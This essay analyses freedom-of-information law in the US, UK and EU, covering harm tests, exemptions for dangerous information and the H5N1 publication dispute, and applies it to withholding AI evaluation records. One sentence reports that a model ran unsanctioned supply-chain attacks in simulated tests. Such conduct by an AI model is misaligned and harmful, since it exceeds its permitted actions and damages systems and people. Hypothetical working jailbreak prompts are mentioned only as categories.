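The leading case on what an agency must show arose from an FBI investigation of a school bomb threat. In June 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press employee and sent the anonymous suspect a link to a fake news story. The link installed tracking software that led the FBI to a 15-year-old student. News organisations were furious when the impersonation became public in 2014. The Associated Press and the Reporters Committee requested the FBI's internal records about it, and the FBI withheld many under Exemption 5, which protects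 officials' internal deliberations so that they can speak candidly.

In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the FBI tried to show harm mainly through two paragraphs that covered all of its deliberative records at once. It predicted that employees would be "less candid and more circumspect" if they knew the public might read their preliminary opinions. Judge Millett pointed out that the FBI had made this prediction in almost the same words in an unrelated case in 2008, eight years before Congress required agencies to show harm. She held that an agency must explain how disclosing specific information in a record would, not merely could, cause a specific harm to its deliberations.

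The weakest claim concerned forms the FBI had filled in to list factual errors in the Justice Department inspector general's draft report on the affair. Each form had spaces for the location of the error, the disputed fact and the correction. The FBI claimed that releasing the forms would make employees afraid to share "unrefined opinions". Millett answered that the forms contained facts, and that the law obliged the FBI to help the inspector general in any case. Her second point also applies to AI incident reports that the law requires.

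Millett cited a case from the year before, *Machado Amadis v. Department of State*, as an example of a sufficient showing. The government had withheld parts of two records, four pages in total. In its declaration, it spent several pages, about the length of the records themselves, explaining what those passages contributed to decisions on administrative appeals and what damage their release would do.

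The same standard would work well for dangerous information. Suppose an agency withheld a file of tests on an AI model's safeguards. "Release would help malicious actors" would be boilerplate, because an official could write it about any page in the file. In a better declaration, the official might state that pages 12 to 15 contain a prompt that still defeats the filter on a model in public use, that anyone could copy it, and that the developer has not found a repair. The official would then find it hard to justify withholding page 11, which does not contain the prompt.

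Millett did let the FBI withhold emails in which its director, James Comey, and other leaders discussed how to answer the criticism, and emails about changing its undercover tactics. The declarations explained the harm of releasing these emails no better than they did for the other records, but she thought the harm was obvious from the context.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press celebrated its win on appeal, writing in *D.C. Circuit* that the rule had teeth. Less than a year later, the trial judge found the government's new declarations sufficient and ruled for the government, according to the Department of Justice's *The Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI*. In the HSBC case too, the requesters won on appeal and the government then won in the trial court. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the rule may improve agencies' explanations more than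 it increases what they release.

### When the judge thinks the harm is obvious

Millett's treatment of the Comey emails has become important. A military judge convicted David Rudometkin, an army officer, of rape and other offences, and he was serving a seventeen-year sentence. The Army later suspended that judge over an affair. A second judge refused Rudometkin a mistrial and soon afterwards became chief trial judge of the military commissions. Rudometkin requested the records of that appointment, and the government redacted parts of the 83 pages it produced.

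In *David J. Rudometkin v. United States of America*, Judge Edwards (2025) conceded that the government's claims of harm had "the flavor of the boilerplate" that his court had rejected before. But he accepted them because he thought that exposing frank advice about candidates for a senior military post would plainly discourage such advice in future. Four entries in the Vaughn index were also too vague, but the official's second declaration filled the gaps.

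Edwards described this as a route for rare situations, but it could become common for hazardous AI information. Most judges would readily accept that a file on AI and biological weapons is sensitive, so an agency might succeed with a declaration that would have failed for less sensitive records. That would be a mistake where only part of the file is dangerous, as with the novice virology trial, whose completion rates were harmless enough to publish.

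The duty to split records partly guards against this, and Rudometkin won on that ground. An official had gone through the documents line by line and separated exempt from non-exempt text. But he had not said whether any of the exempt text could be released without harm, so Edwards sent the case back. Edwards took the wording of this requirement from the D.C. Circuit's *Amara Emuwa v. DHS*, a 2024 ruling on asylum officers' assessments of applicants. However, any agency can now add the missing statement to its standard declaration. Unless judges sometimes read the records, they will find it hard to tell which officials have checked for harm.

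Rudometkin also argued that the government cannot use Exemption 5 to hide misconduct. Edwards rejected this because FOIA has no public-interest override for Exemption 5. Once an agency has shown that disclosure would cause harm, it doesn't matter how much the public would learn from the record.

### Where the rule does not reach, and arguing by group

The 2016 amendment does not apply to Exemption 3, which covers information that other statutes keep secret. Some exception was necessary because an agency can hardly release what another law forbids it to release. But the amendment excludes everything that Exemption 3 covers, even where the other statute gives officials some choice.

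The amendment changes little for several other exemptions. Mulvey and Holzerland report in *Updates from the Courts* that a trial judge ruled in 2024 that properly classified information always meets the test, because classification already requires a prediction of significant harm. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press writes in its guide that some trial judges say much the same of Exemption 7(E), which covers law-enforcement techniques and guidelines, at least where the agency must show a risk that people will evade the law. One judge reasoned similarly about Exemption 7(F), which covers danger to life, when the Department of Homeland Security withheld the size of the President's Secret Service detail.

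The amendment could matter more for companies' confidential information under Exemption 4. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that agencies can withhold this information only if disclosure would foreseeably harm the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied it. The ruling restores some of the protection against needless secrecy that the Supreme Court removed in 2019. But this is an odd test for hazardous AI information, because danger to the public does not count.

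Even where the amendment applies in full, an agency can save effort by arguing harm for a group of similar records, as the labour board did with its witness statements. Millett allowed this as long as the agency shows the basis and likelihood of harm separately for each group. Edwards added that the records in a group must be alike and the groups clearly distinct. Training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2024) accordingly tell FOIA officers that their analysis must be specific to the case but that they can present it by category.

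Grouping records is in some tension with the history of the amendment, whose supporters in Congress spoke of harm from "particular documents". Whether the method is still case-by-case in practice depends largely on how an agency draws the groups. "Prompts that still defeat the safeguards of a model in use" is a sensible group, because every member shares the feature that makes it dangerous. A group such as "model evaluation records" is too broad for that, because one explanation would have to cover both the attack prompts and the names of the people who scored them.

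### Flood maps for two dams

The D.C. Circuit applied Exemptions 7(E) and 7(F) to physically dangerous information in a dispute over the Amistad and Falcon dams, which stand on the Rio Grande at the US-Mexico border. The US Section of the International Boundary and Water Commission manages the American side. In 2009 the agency dismissed its general counsel, Robert McCarthy, three days after he reported alleged waste, fraud and abuse. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Appeals Court Radically Expands FOIA Safety Exemption*, his allegations included that the dams were in such poor condition that they endangered the public. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a non-profit that represented him, requested the agency's safety records.

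The agency released many documents but withheld an expert report on possible structural defects at Amistad, parts of the emergency plans for both dams, and maps of the areas that would flood if a dam broke. It first relied on Exemption 2, but the Supreme Court narrowed that exemption in *Milner* shortly after PEER sued, so the agency changed its grounds.

In *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section*, Judge Kavanaugh (2014) first asked whether the records were compiled for law-enforcement purposes, as every part of Exemption 7 requires. He held that preventing attacks and keeping order in an emergency were such purposes, and that an agency could have them without being a police force. If later judges agree, a civilian office that tests AI models could probably bring some of its security records within Exemption 7.

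The emergency plans qualified under Exemption 7(E) because criminals could use them to hinder a rescue or obstruct an investigation. Kavanaugh described the required risk of law-breaking as a low bar. On Exemption 7(F), he reasoned that the flood maps would show an attacker which dam to choose and how many people a breach would affect. There was some evidence for this fear, as the Department of Homeland Security had issued an alert about an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up Falcon Dam, and the traffickers had reportedly warned some residents to leave.

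The alert in the file makes withholding the maps look defensible. But Kavanaugh also said that an agency doesn't need concrete evidence in every case, only a reasonable estimate that someone could misuse the information. He expected that agencies could meet this test for most blueprints, maps and emergency plans for critical infrastructure. In PEER's *Ruling Vastly Expands Official Secrecy on Infrastructure*, the group's lawyer Paula Dinerstein complained that agencies could now withhold even phone books if an official could imagine a criminal use for them. She exaggerated, but she was right that it is hard to say what would fail the test.

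Withholding the records weakened accountability in an unusually clear way. According to PEER, the agency had acknowledged outside reviews that found both dams in "urgent" need of repair, and it withheld more than 75 flood maps along with a summary of the people and structures at greatest risk. The people whom the secrecy protected from attackers also needed to know whether they lived in the path of the water. Kavanaugh considered only how release could endanger them. A test that also weighed the danger of not knowing might have led to a different result, or to a compromise that let residents look up their own addresses.

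The agency had withheld the expert report under Exemption 5, which covers the government's internal documents, so Kavanaugh sent the question back for the trial judge to find out whether Mexican officials had helped to write it. The ruling on the report did not depend on danger, though an account of weak points in a dam's foundations might be as useful to a saboteur as a flood map.

### How specific a danger must be

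Kavanaugh read "any individual" in Exemption 7(F) more broadly than the Second Circuit had six years earlier, in a case about photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan. The American Civil Liberties Union and others had requested records on the treatment of prisoners in 2003, and a trial judge, Alvin Hellerstein, ordered the release of 21 photographs, almost all redacted to protect the prisoners' identities. The government argued that publication would provoke attacks on American troops, their allies and civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan.

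John Gleeson, who would later read the HSBC report, wrote the appeals court's opinion. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Defense*, Gleeson (2008) assumed that disclosure would probably endanger someone. He still ruled against the government, because it had to identify at least one individual "with reasonable specificity" and show a danger to that person. Someone may be identifiable without being named, for instance as a relative or co-worker of a named person, but not merely as a member of a population of millions.

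Gleeson argued that if an agency could add up tiny risks across two countries, it could meet the test for almost anything. No particular person can reasonably expect to die in a car accident today, for example, but somebody certainly will. He also thought the government's reading would turn Exemption 7(F) into a second classification system without the safeguards of the existing one. The President's rules on classification forbid officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but Exemption 7(F) contains no such prohibition.

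The statistical argument is right about how easily such claims succeed, but it deals poorly with the worst hazards from AI. Detailed advice on producing a pandemic virus might add very little to any one person's risk and still have a terrible expected harm, because the risk falls on everybody. Under Gleeson's reading, an agency could use Exemption 7(F) to withhold a document that endangered a single informant, but not that advice. He would presumably answer that the agency should classify such a record, but classification works only for information that the government owns or controls.

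The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because Gleeson had indicated, as Kavanaugh pointed out, that people living below a dam would be specific enough. In any case, Gleeson's reading is no longer binding, since the Supreme Court vacated the decision in 2009. The requesters had won under the harm test, but in the same year Congress replaced that test for the photographs with a special statute. Justia's *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Defense* (2018) summarises what followed. The statute covers photographs taken between 11 September 2001 and 22 January 2009, and allows the government to withhold them once the Secretary of Defense certifies that disclosure would endanger Americans abroad. After another decade of litigation, the Second Circuit accepted such a certificate.

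### Deference

Before that last appeal, Hellerstein had again ruled against the government in *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. Department of Defense et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2017). He observed that the enemy in Iraq had changed and that the United States had far fewer troops there, who were advising instead of fighting. The Secretary's prediction of danger had stayed the same. The appeals court, however, was satisfied by the review behind the certificate, which had included recommendations from several senior commanders.

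Judges have good reasons to defer to agencies. They don't receive intelligence briefings, and wrongly releasing a record can do irreversible harm. Kavanaugh quoted his court's view that it is "unwise to undertake searching judicial review" of predictions about national security. But the strictness of a harm test depends on how closely someone checks the agency's prediction. If an agency needs no concrete evidence, and the judge accepts whatever its officials reasonably say, a broad class of records can become secret without anyone having defined the class.

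In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges could not examine classified records to see whether officials had been right to classify them. Congress reversed this the following year, allowing judges to inspect the records privately. It also strengthened the duty to release the harmless parts of records, because agencies had been mixing ordinary papers into huge investigative files and then claiming that the files were too difficult to sift. Both reforms depend on someone reading the material. A judge can review 21 photographs, but a thousand pages is harder, and the logs of a large AI evaluation might run to millions of lines.

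### Delay and volume

All these safeguards come late, because an agency generally files its declarations and index only after a requester has sued, and many requesters never sue. The news site NOTUS described a lawsuit as the only option left to people whose requests and appeals have stalled. In the HSBC, FBI and Rudometkin cases, the agency had failed to answer at least one request properly before the requester went to court.

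FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to respond, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. According to Department of Justice figures for fiscal 2025, agencies fall far short of meeting these deadlines.

| Government-wide measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests past the legal deadline at year's end | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Average time for a simple request | 44 days | 49 days |
| Complex requests that took more than 100 days | 19% | 25% |
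| Overdue appeals within agencies at year's end | 5,382 | 11,652 |
| Full-time FOIA staff, or equivalent | 5,628 | 4,823 |

Average waits vary widely between agencies. Fifty-eight agencies handled simple requests in 20 days or less on average, whereas the Department of Education took 171 days, according to *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, an essay by the FOIA lawyer Adam Marshall for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He writes that many reporters have given up on the law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. Delay probably does more harm for AI than for most subjects, because developers replace their models so quickly. Test results disclosed after two years may be safe to publish by then, but they come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

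Staff cuts explain only part of the delay. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the office that mediates FOIA disputes, compares staffing and backlogs by agency. The Department of Commerce lost a quarter of its FOIA staff and its backlog grew by 40%, but the Department of Defense's backlog grew by 42% even though it lost almost no FOIA staff. The Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation each increased their staff by at least half, and their backlogs fell by more than 70%, though both had started with fewer than 800 overdue requests.

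Agencies can reasonably reply that it is unrealistic to expect FOIA officers to assess technical hazards at this volume. In 2025, each full-time worker closed an average of about 340 requests, or more than one every working day. That is too little time to work out whether a laboratory protocol contains the step that a novice would be missing. The officer can ask a specialist, as the training slides advise, but may then have to wait for an answer. Agencies referred documents to one another for advice 8,117 times in 2025, and 4,124 consultations were still pending at the end of the year, about six months' work at the current pace.

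The reply's point about expertise is stronger than its point about volume. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, and agencies seldom cite Exemption 7(F), so requests for dangerous technical records are probably rare enough for the government to send them to a small specialist team, if it were willing to pay for one. The government spent $661 million on FOIA in 2025, including about $51 million on litigation.

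Several agencies, including Homeland Security and the National Archives, have tried AI tools for handling requests. Marshall sees little risk in using them to acknowledge requests or remove duplicates, but much more in using them for the law's central decisions. In 2024 a subcommittee of the federal FOIA advisory committee called on the Department of Justice to issue guidance on the subject, but the department had not done so when Marshall wrote in September 2026.

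## Public-interest tests and presumptions in British and European law

Many exemptions in Britain's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000) have a public-interest override, unlike the exemption at issue in the Rudometkin case. An authority can use these qualified exemptions only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, the authority must disclose, whereas under the US Defense Department's section 130e the department can withhold. The other exemptions are absolute, so the authority can use them without considering the public interest. Either type may be class-based or require the authority to show prejudice, the Act's usual word for harm.

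| | Absolute | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Class-based | Section 23: information from or about security bodies | Section 35: making of government policy |
| Harm-based | Section 36 (conduct of public affairs), but only for records held by the two Houses of Parliament | Section 24: national security |

Most exemptions in the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 are qualified, meaning they are subject to a public-interest test. Parliament has made harm-based exemptions absolute, with no such test, almost only for its own records. Section 43, which protects commercial interests, is qualified and has a class-based part for trade secrets and a harm-based part for other information.

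### Security bodies and national security

Section 23 covers information that a listed security body supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to such a body. The list includes the domestic intelligence service MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Read literally, the section covers even a council's letter about parking outside GCHQ. ICO's *Section 23* tells authorities that they need not show that disclosure would prejudice these bodies' work. A minister can also certify that information falls within the section, and the certificate is conclusive unless a tribunal overturns it on appeal.

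Section 24 applies only to information outside section 23, and only where secrecy is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". The ICO reads "required" as reasonably necessary. Disclosure must carry a real possibility of undermining national security, even if indirectly. The authority must then weigh the public interest.

In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for a contractor's report on online disinformation during the 2024 general election. DSIT withheld all of it, saying that no redaction could make it safe to release. It also refused to say how many times it had referred material to social media companies in June 2024, arguing that such figures would let hostile states gauge Britain's priorities and resources. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) *Decision notice* (2025), DSIT released a redacted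 version of the report and the June figure, ten, after the requester complained. The ICO read the unredacted report and upheld the remaining redactions.

DSIT's first prediction of harm was clearly too broad, and the department corrected it only nine months after the request, when an outside body was investigating. The requester also objected that DSIT's arguments were generic. This objection had some merit, since they included the mosaic argument. DSIT gave some of its more specific reasons to the ICO in confidence, so he could not answer them.

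### Leaving a whole body outside the Act

Parliament can also exclude an organisation from the Act altogether. In 2022 it excluded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which it created to fund high-risk research with a planned budget of £800 million. mySociety's *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) calls such exclusions very unusual, and gives the Queen and MI5 as other examples. An exclusion is the broadest possible category, because it depends only on who holds the information. Nobody has to show harm or weigh the public interest, and the ICO has no refusal to review.

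The government's reason was that ARIA would be small, and ministers wanted to spare it the burden of answering requests. Lord Vallance, then science minister, defended the decision in the House of Lords in July 2025, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025). He said ARIA had spent 300 hours in a few months on requests for environmental information alone, which it must still answer. He also recalled that the founders of the US agency on which ARIA is based thought foreign imitators had failed because they controlled their researchers too tightly.

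Critics pointed out that this US agency, now called DARPA, has always been subject to FOIA. Vallance replied that DARPA is much larger. But openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row* reported that Britain's research councils had averaged fewer than 50 requests a year. The Act also already lets authorities refuse requests that would cost too much to answer. The Campaign for Freedom of Information argued, in a statement carried in Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law* (2021), that existing exemptions would protect sensitive research and commercial secrets. The critics' case seems stronger, since even 300 hours of work is a small burden for an agency with hundreds of millions of pounds to spend.

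The news site openDemocracy asked BEIS, the department then responsible for ARIA, for the evidence behind the exclusion. BEIS refused under section 35. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022), the Commissioner agreed that the material belonged to the exempt class but ordered its release because the public interest favoured disclosure. The government had already announced the exclusion when the request arrived, which weakened its case for keeping its discussions private. The Commissioner also gave weight to the fact that the policy would itself reduce scrutiny of a public body, and doubted that disclosure would make officials less frank.

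So the override worked even though the exemption was class-based, but the decision came too late, in April 2022, two months after the bill became law. The Lords had rejected an amendment to bring ARIA under the Act by only 134 votes to 126, and the Commissioner thought that earlier disclosure would have helped the parliamentary debate. The override is also hard to predict. On the same day, in ICO's *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy* (2022), the Commissioner let BEIS use section 35 to withhold other information about ARIA.

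One case gives some evidence of what ARIA would withhold if it had to justify each decision. In August 2024 Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin used the environmental-information rules to ask about its climate-monitoring projects. ARIA argued that the information was not environmental. *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025), written for Prospect by a former government lawyer, calls that argument ludicrous. The ICO also disagreed with ARIA, which then disclosed the planned research outputs of 11 organisations. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), ARIA released nine in full and redacted technical details from the other two. The ICO accepted those redactions because disclosure would harm the researchers commercially. Climate sensors are fairly harmless, so the case is weak evidence of how much ARIA would redact from dangerous work. The rules also give no access to ARIA's AI research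 unless that research concerns the environment.

The exclusion has limits. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) requires ARIA to publish the recipients of its programme funding, except where national security makes them sensitive, and allows the department to disclose information it holds about ARIA. A document that can't be requested from ARIA could therefore be open to a request once the department has a copy. ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) that the exemption was not a mandate to operate in secret. He described a useful check that ARIA had chosen to create, an outside committee that can see all the project information in ARIA's climate-cooling programme and voice concerns publicly but cannot stop a project.

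### Asking for an unpublished AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has no such exclusion. It moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, so the Cabinet Office would now answer a request for its records.

In a hypothetical case, a journalist requests the Institute's unpublished report on whether a new model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The developer gave the Institute access voluntarily, under a confidentiality agreement. The Cabinet Office would have to assess the report part by part, because different sections of the Act protect different material.

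| Part of the report | Main section | What the Cabinet Office must establish | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages supplied by GCHQ | 23 | That GCHQ supplied them | Withhold |
| A jailbreak that still works | 24, or 38 on health and safety | Likely harm, and that secrecy serves the public better | Withhold |
| The developer's technical notes | 41 | That the developer could sue for breach of confidence | Withhold |
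| Results that might cost the developer sales | 43 | Likely commercial harm, and that secrecy serves the public better | Uncertain |
| Advice to ministers on a planned AI law | 35 | That it concerns policy, and that secrecy serves the public better | Withhold while ministers are still deciding |
| Overall scores and a general account of the method | 24 or 43 | The same as above for those sections | Release, at least in part |

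Before any of this, the Cabinet Office might refuse to say whether the report exists, which the Act allows where confirming or denying it would itself reveal exempt information. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the Institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The minister replied, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities. That position would be weak if the developer had already announced the test. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal ordered the tax authority to say whether it held records on its compliance team's use of language models, after the authority had at first admitted that it did.

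Section 41 is an absolute exemption, but the public interest still matters because a court will not enforce a duty of confidence if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. Officials therefore have to consider whether the developer's lawsuit would fail for that reason. The section also covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else, so the Institute's own scores would probably fall outside it, even though the developer supplied the model.

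The Cabinet Office could argue under section 36 that developers would stop cooperating if the AI Security Institute's findings became public. This is a serious argument while testing remains voluntary. In December 2025 the ICO let DSIT use sections 36 and 43 to withhold records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment (ICO, 2025). But the Institute already publishes some unflattering results. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Officials would struggle to argue that a bare result like this endangers national security or drives developers away.

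A 2026 ICO decision suggests that authorities might be able to withhold dangerous information without showing that it is dangerous. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, the requester wanted the evaluation of AI tools that the Home Office had piloted for processing asylum applications. The ICO upheld the refusal under sections 35 and 41, neither of which contains a prejudice test. An authority holding dangerous information can likewise choose whichever exemption is easiest to establish, so a reviewer may never consider the danger itself.

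### General presumptions in European Union law

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the EU's institutions. An institution must refuse access where disclosure "would undermine" certain interests. For public security and defence, this harm test has no public-interest override, a combination that the British Parliament reserved for itself. For commercial interests and for inspections, investigations and audits, the institution must still release the document if an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

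This system is case-by-case on paper, but the Court of Justice of the European Union made it partly categorical in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010). The European Commission was investigating whether government support for Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau, a German glassmaker, was unlawful state aid. In 2002 the company requested the Commission's files on the aid. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would undermine its investigation. A lower court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not assessed each document individually.

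The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in three main steps:

1. An institution must normally explain how access to a document could "specifically and effectively" undermine the protected interest.
2. It may instead rely on a general presumption for a category of documents, because similar considerations are likely to apply to documents of the same nature.
3. The rules on state-aid investigations give a company no right to see the Commission's file. A right to the same file under the transparency regulation would upset that system, so the Commission may presume that disclosure would harm the investigation.

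Once a presumption applies, the institution need not examine each document, explain what harm disclosing it would do, or search for harmless parts to release. The requester can rebut the presumption by showing that a particular document falls outside it or that a higher public interest justifies disclosure. The glassmaker showed neither. It relied on its own interest as the recipient of the aid, which the Court did not count as a public interest.

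The company had warned that the Commission's approach would create a categorical exemption for state-aid procedures. It was nearly right, although the public-interest override still applies and an institution may still choose to examine the documents. The first route to rebuttal is especially hard because the requester must usually argue about documents she has never seen. She might succeed if a document is already public or ended up in the file from another procedure. Under the US harm test, by contrast, the agency must justify withholding each group of records before the requester has to prove anything.

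The Court has extended this reasoning to other files. Lexgo's *The Court of Justice allows the Commission to rely on general presumptions* (2014) reports that the Court accepted a presumption for cartel investigations. The Commission may eventually seek a similar presumption for the safety documents that AI developers send it, perhaps citing the confidentiality article in the EU AI Act. The comparison with state aid is imperfect, because the Court relied heavily on who may take part in that procedure. But if the argument succeeded, the Commission could give the same initial refusal to a request for a developer's organisation chart as to one for its working attack prompts.

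### The Tshwane Principles

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, offer a non-binding standard for judging these systems. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts, and completed them in the South African municipality of Tshwane.

Under the Principles, a government may withhold information on national-security grounds only if a law provides for it and disclosure poses a real and identifiable risk of significant harm to a legitimate security interest. That risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure, and the restriction must be the least restrictive means available. The government must give specific reasons, which an independent body and the courts can review, and a minister's certificate is not conclusive. The government also may not exempt a whole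 public authority from disclosure or withhold information merely because a particular body produced it.

Section 24 comes closest to meeting this standard, since it combines a harm test with a public-interest test and outside review. But its threshold for harm is low, because the ICO accepts indirect effects and does not require them to be significant. Section 23 clearly fails because it protects information based on its source, with no harm test or public-interest override. The right to appeal against a certificate does not fix this. The exclusions of MI5 and ARIA also fail, although the government never justified ARIA's on security grounds.

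The EU's exception for public security meets the requirement of harm but not the requirement to weigh the public interest. General presumptions arose in commercial investigations, mostly outside the Principles' scope. But an institution that used one to keep AI files secret for security reasons would not have to give the specific explanation that the Principles require.

The Principles still use categories. They list subjects that a state may legitimately protect, such as defence plans and the capabilities of weapons systems, but the government must still show the risk and weigh the public interest before withholding information on them. A list of AI hazards could work in the same way. If it included "working methods for defeating a model's safeguards", officials would know to check such information for harm, but they would still have to decide in each case whether to withhold it.

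## Review of dangerous biological research before publication

From 2012, American officials used a list of this kind to decide which biological research needed a closer look. Much research in the life sciences is dual-use, meaning it has a legitimate purpose but someone could also misuse it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, therefore singled out a much smaller group called "dual use research of concern". NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes this as research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

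Officials used a list to select dangerous biological research for review, and reviewers then judged the risks and benefits of each project. A policy that the government launched on 29 March 2012 required funding agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The policy also listed seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent resistant to treatment. If a project involved both a listed agent and a listed experiment, reviewers asked whether someone could directly misuse the results and how to reduce the risk.

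The list saves a lot of work, because an official can check thousands of grants against 15 names but can't think hard about each one. However, a list misses any danger its drafters didn't foresee, and reviewers never see the projects it misses.

### Two bird-flu papers

The government launched the policy during a dispute over H5N1, a bird-flu virus that has killed about half the people known to have caught it. In autumn 2011 the government had asked the NSABB to review two manuscripts. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent the other to *Nature*. Both had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. Until then, nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread this way between mammals. The papers were therefore a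 valuable warning, but they might also help someone make such a virus.

For the first time, the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In 2005, it had reviewed two papers on reconstructing the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic and supported open publication. The government passed the new recommendation to the journals in December 2011, as CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported, but it was not binding. The editors would consider leaving out the details only if flu researchers and health officials could still get them. The government began work on a secure channel for this, which would have been a form of tiered disclosure.

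In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. NIH (2012) announced that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, would observe the pause too. In February the World Health Organization called a meeting of 22 experts, who concluded that redaction would not work for these two papers because complex national and international laws made it too hard to quickly create and regulate a channel for the missing details, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reported that they preferred to publish both papers whole after a delay. The 22 included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had paid for the work, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium,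 calls for full publication* (2012). Their participation makes the consensus somewhat less persuasive, though the legal obstacle was real.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. By then Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their manuscripts, and their colleagues in public health had new data on how the virus was evolving in nature. One of the two had also clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board this time voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific revisions.

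| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | Probably not, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed to be both |
| Would it help health officials? | Yes, it could improve surveillance and decisions about vaccines | Perhaps later, but existing surveillance could not spot such a virus in time, and officials might watch for the wrong changes |
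| What would secrecy cost? | Other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be holding back health information | Cooperation mattered, but the benefits of publishing would probably not come soon |

The members disagreed mainly about a scientific fact, how dangerous the virus was, even though they had read the same manuscript, questioned its author and heard the same classified security briefing. In its November report, NSABB conceded that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". The two judges who read the HSBC monitor's report also disagreed, but the reviewers here were specialists in the subject, so more expertise would not necessarily have resolved their disagreement.

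The reversal can count for or against case-by-case review. The board changed its mind when it received better information, which a fixed category would not allow. But some of that information came from the authors, so an earlier conversation with them might have prevented months of alarm. Outsiders could read the vote counts and both sides' reasons, but they had trouble judging which view was right because the board met in private and relied partly on unpublished data and classified information.

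The government accepted the advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) wrote that the results had clear value for preparing for a pandemic and did not appear to enable direct misuse. He did not mention the six dissenters' reasons.

### Nothing between open and secret

When the board asked in March about the secure channel, officials replied that they were still looking for one. In November they still had no way to give the results only to people who needed them. NSABB said the choice was between publishing openly and severely restricting the information, for instance by classifying it. American policy had encouraged this division since 1985, when a presidential directive established that if federally funded basic research had to be restricted, it should be restricted by classification. A classified paper would have been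 of little use to health officials in the countries where H5N1 was circulating, because most of them had no American security clearance.

The lack of a channel for restricted sharing probably affected the outcome. The board had first chosen redaction assuming the right people would still get the details. Without a channel, redaction would have kept the details from them as well as from terrorists, and the majority gave considerable weight to the harm of not sharing. Both the majority and the minority wanted the government to build a channel. Anyone who proposes tiers for hazardous AI information should settle in advance who belongs in each tier, who checks their credentials and which laws would restrict sharing, because four months was not long enough to do this for two papers.

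The November report also described four features that might justify restricting a paper:

1. The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm to whole populations.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs or other defences are missing or inadequate.
4. Someone could misuse the results with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

This is a more useful harm test than most of those in freedom-of-information law because it breaks the danger into questions that people can answer separately. It would also apply quite well to an AI jailbreak, where the third question would be whether the developer has a fix. The board left open whether a paper must have all four features. It thought a severe enough risk might justify restriction even if misuse would be difficult or far in the future.

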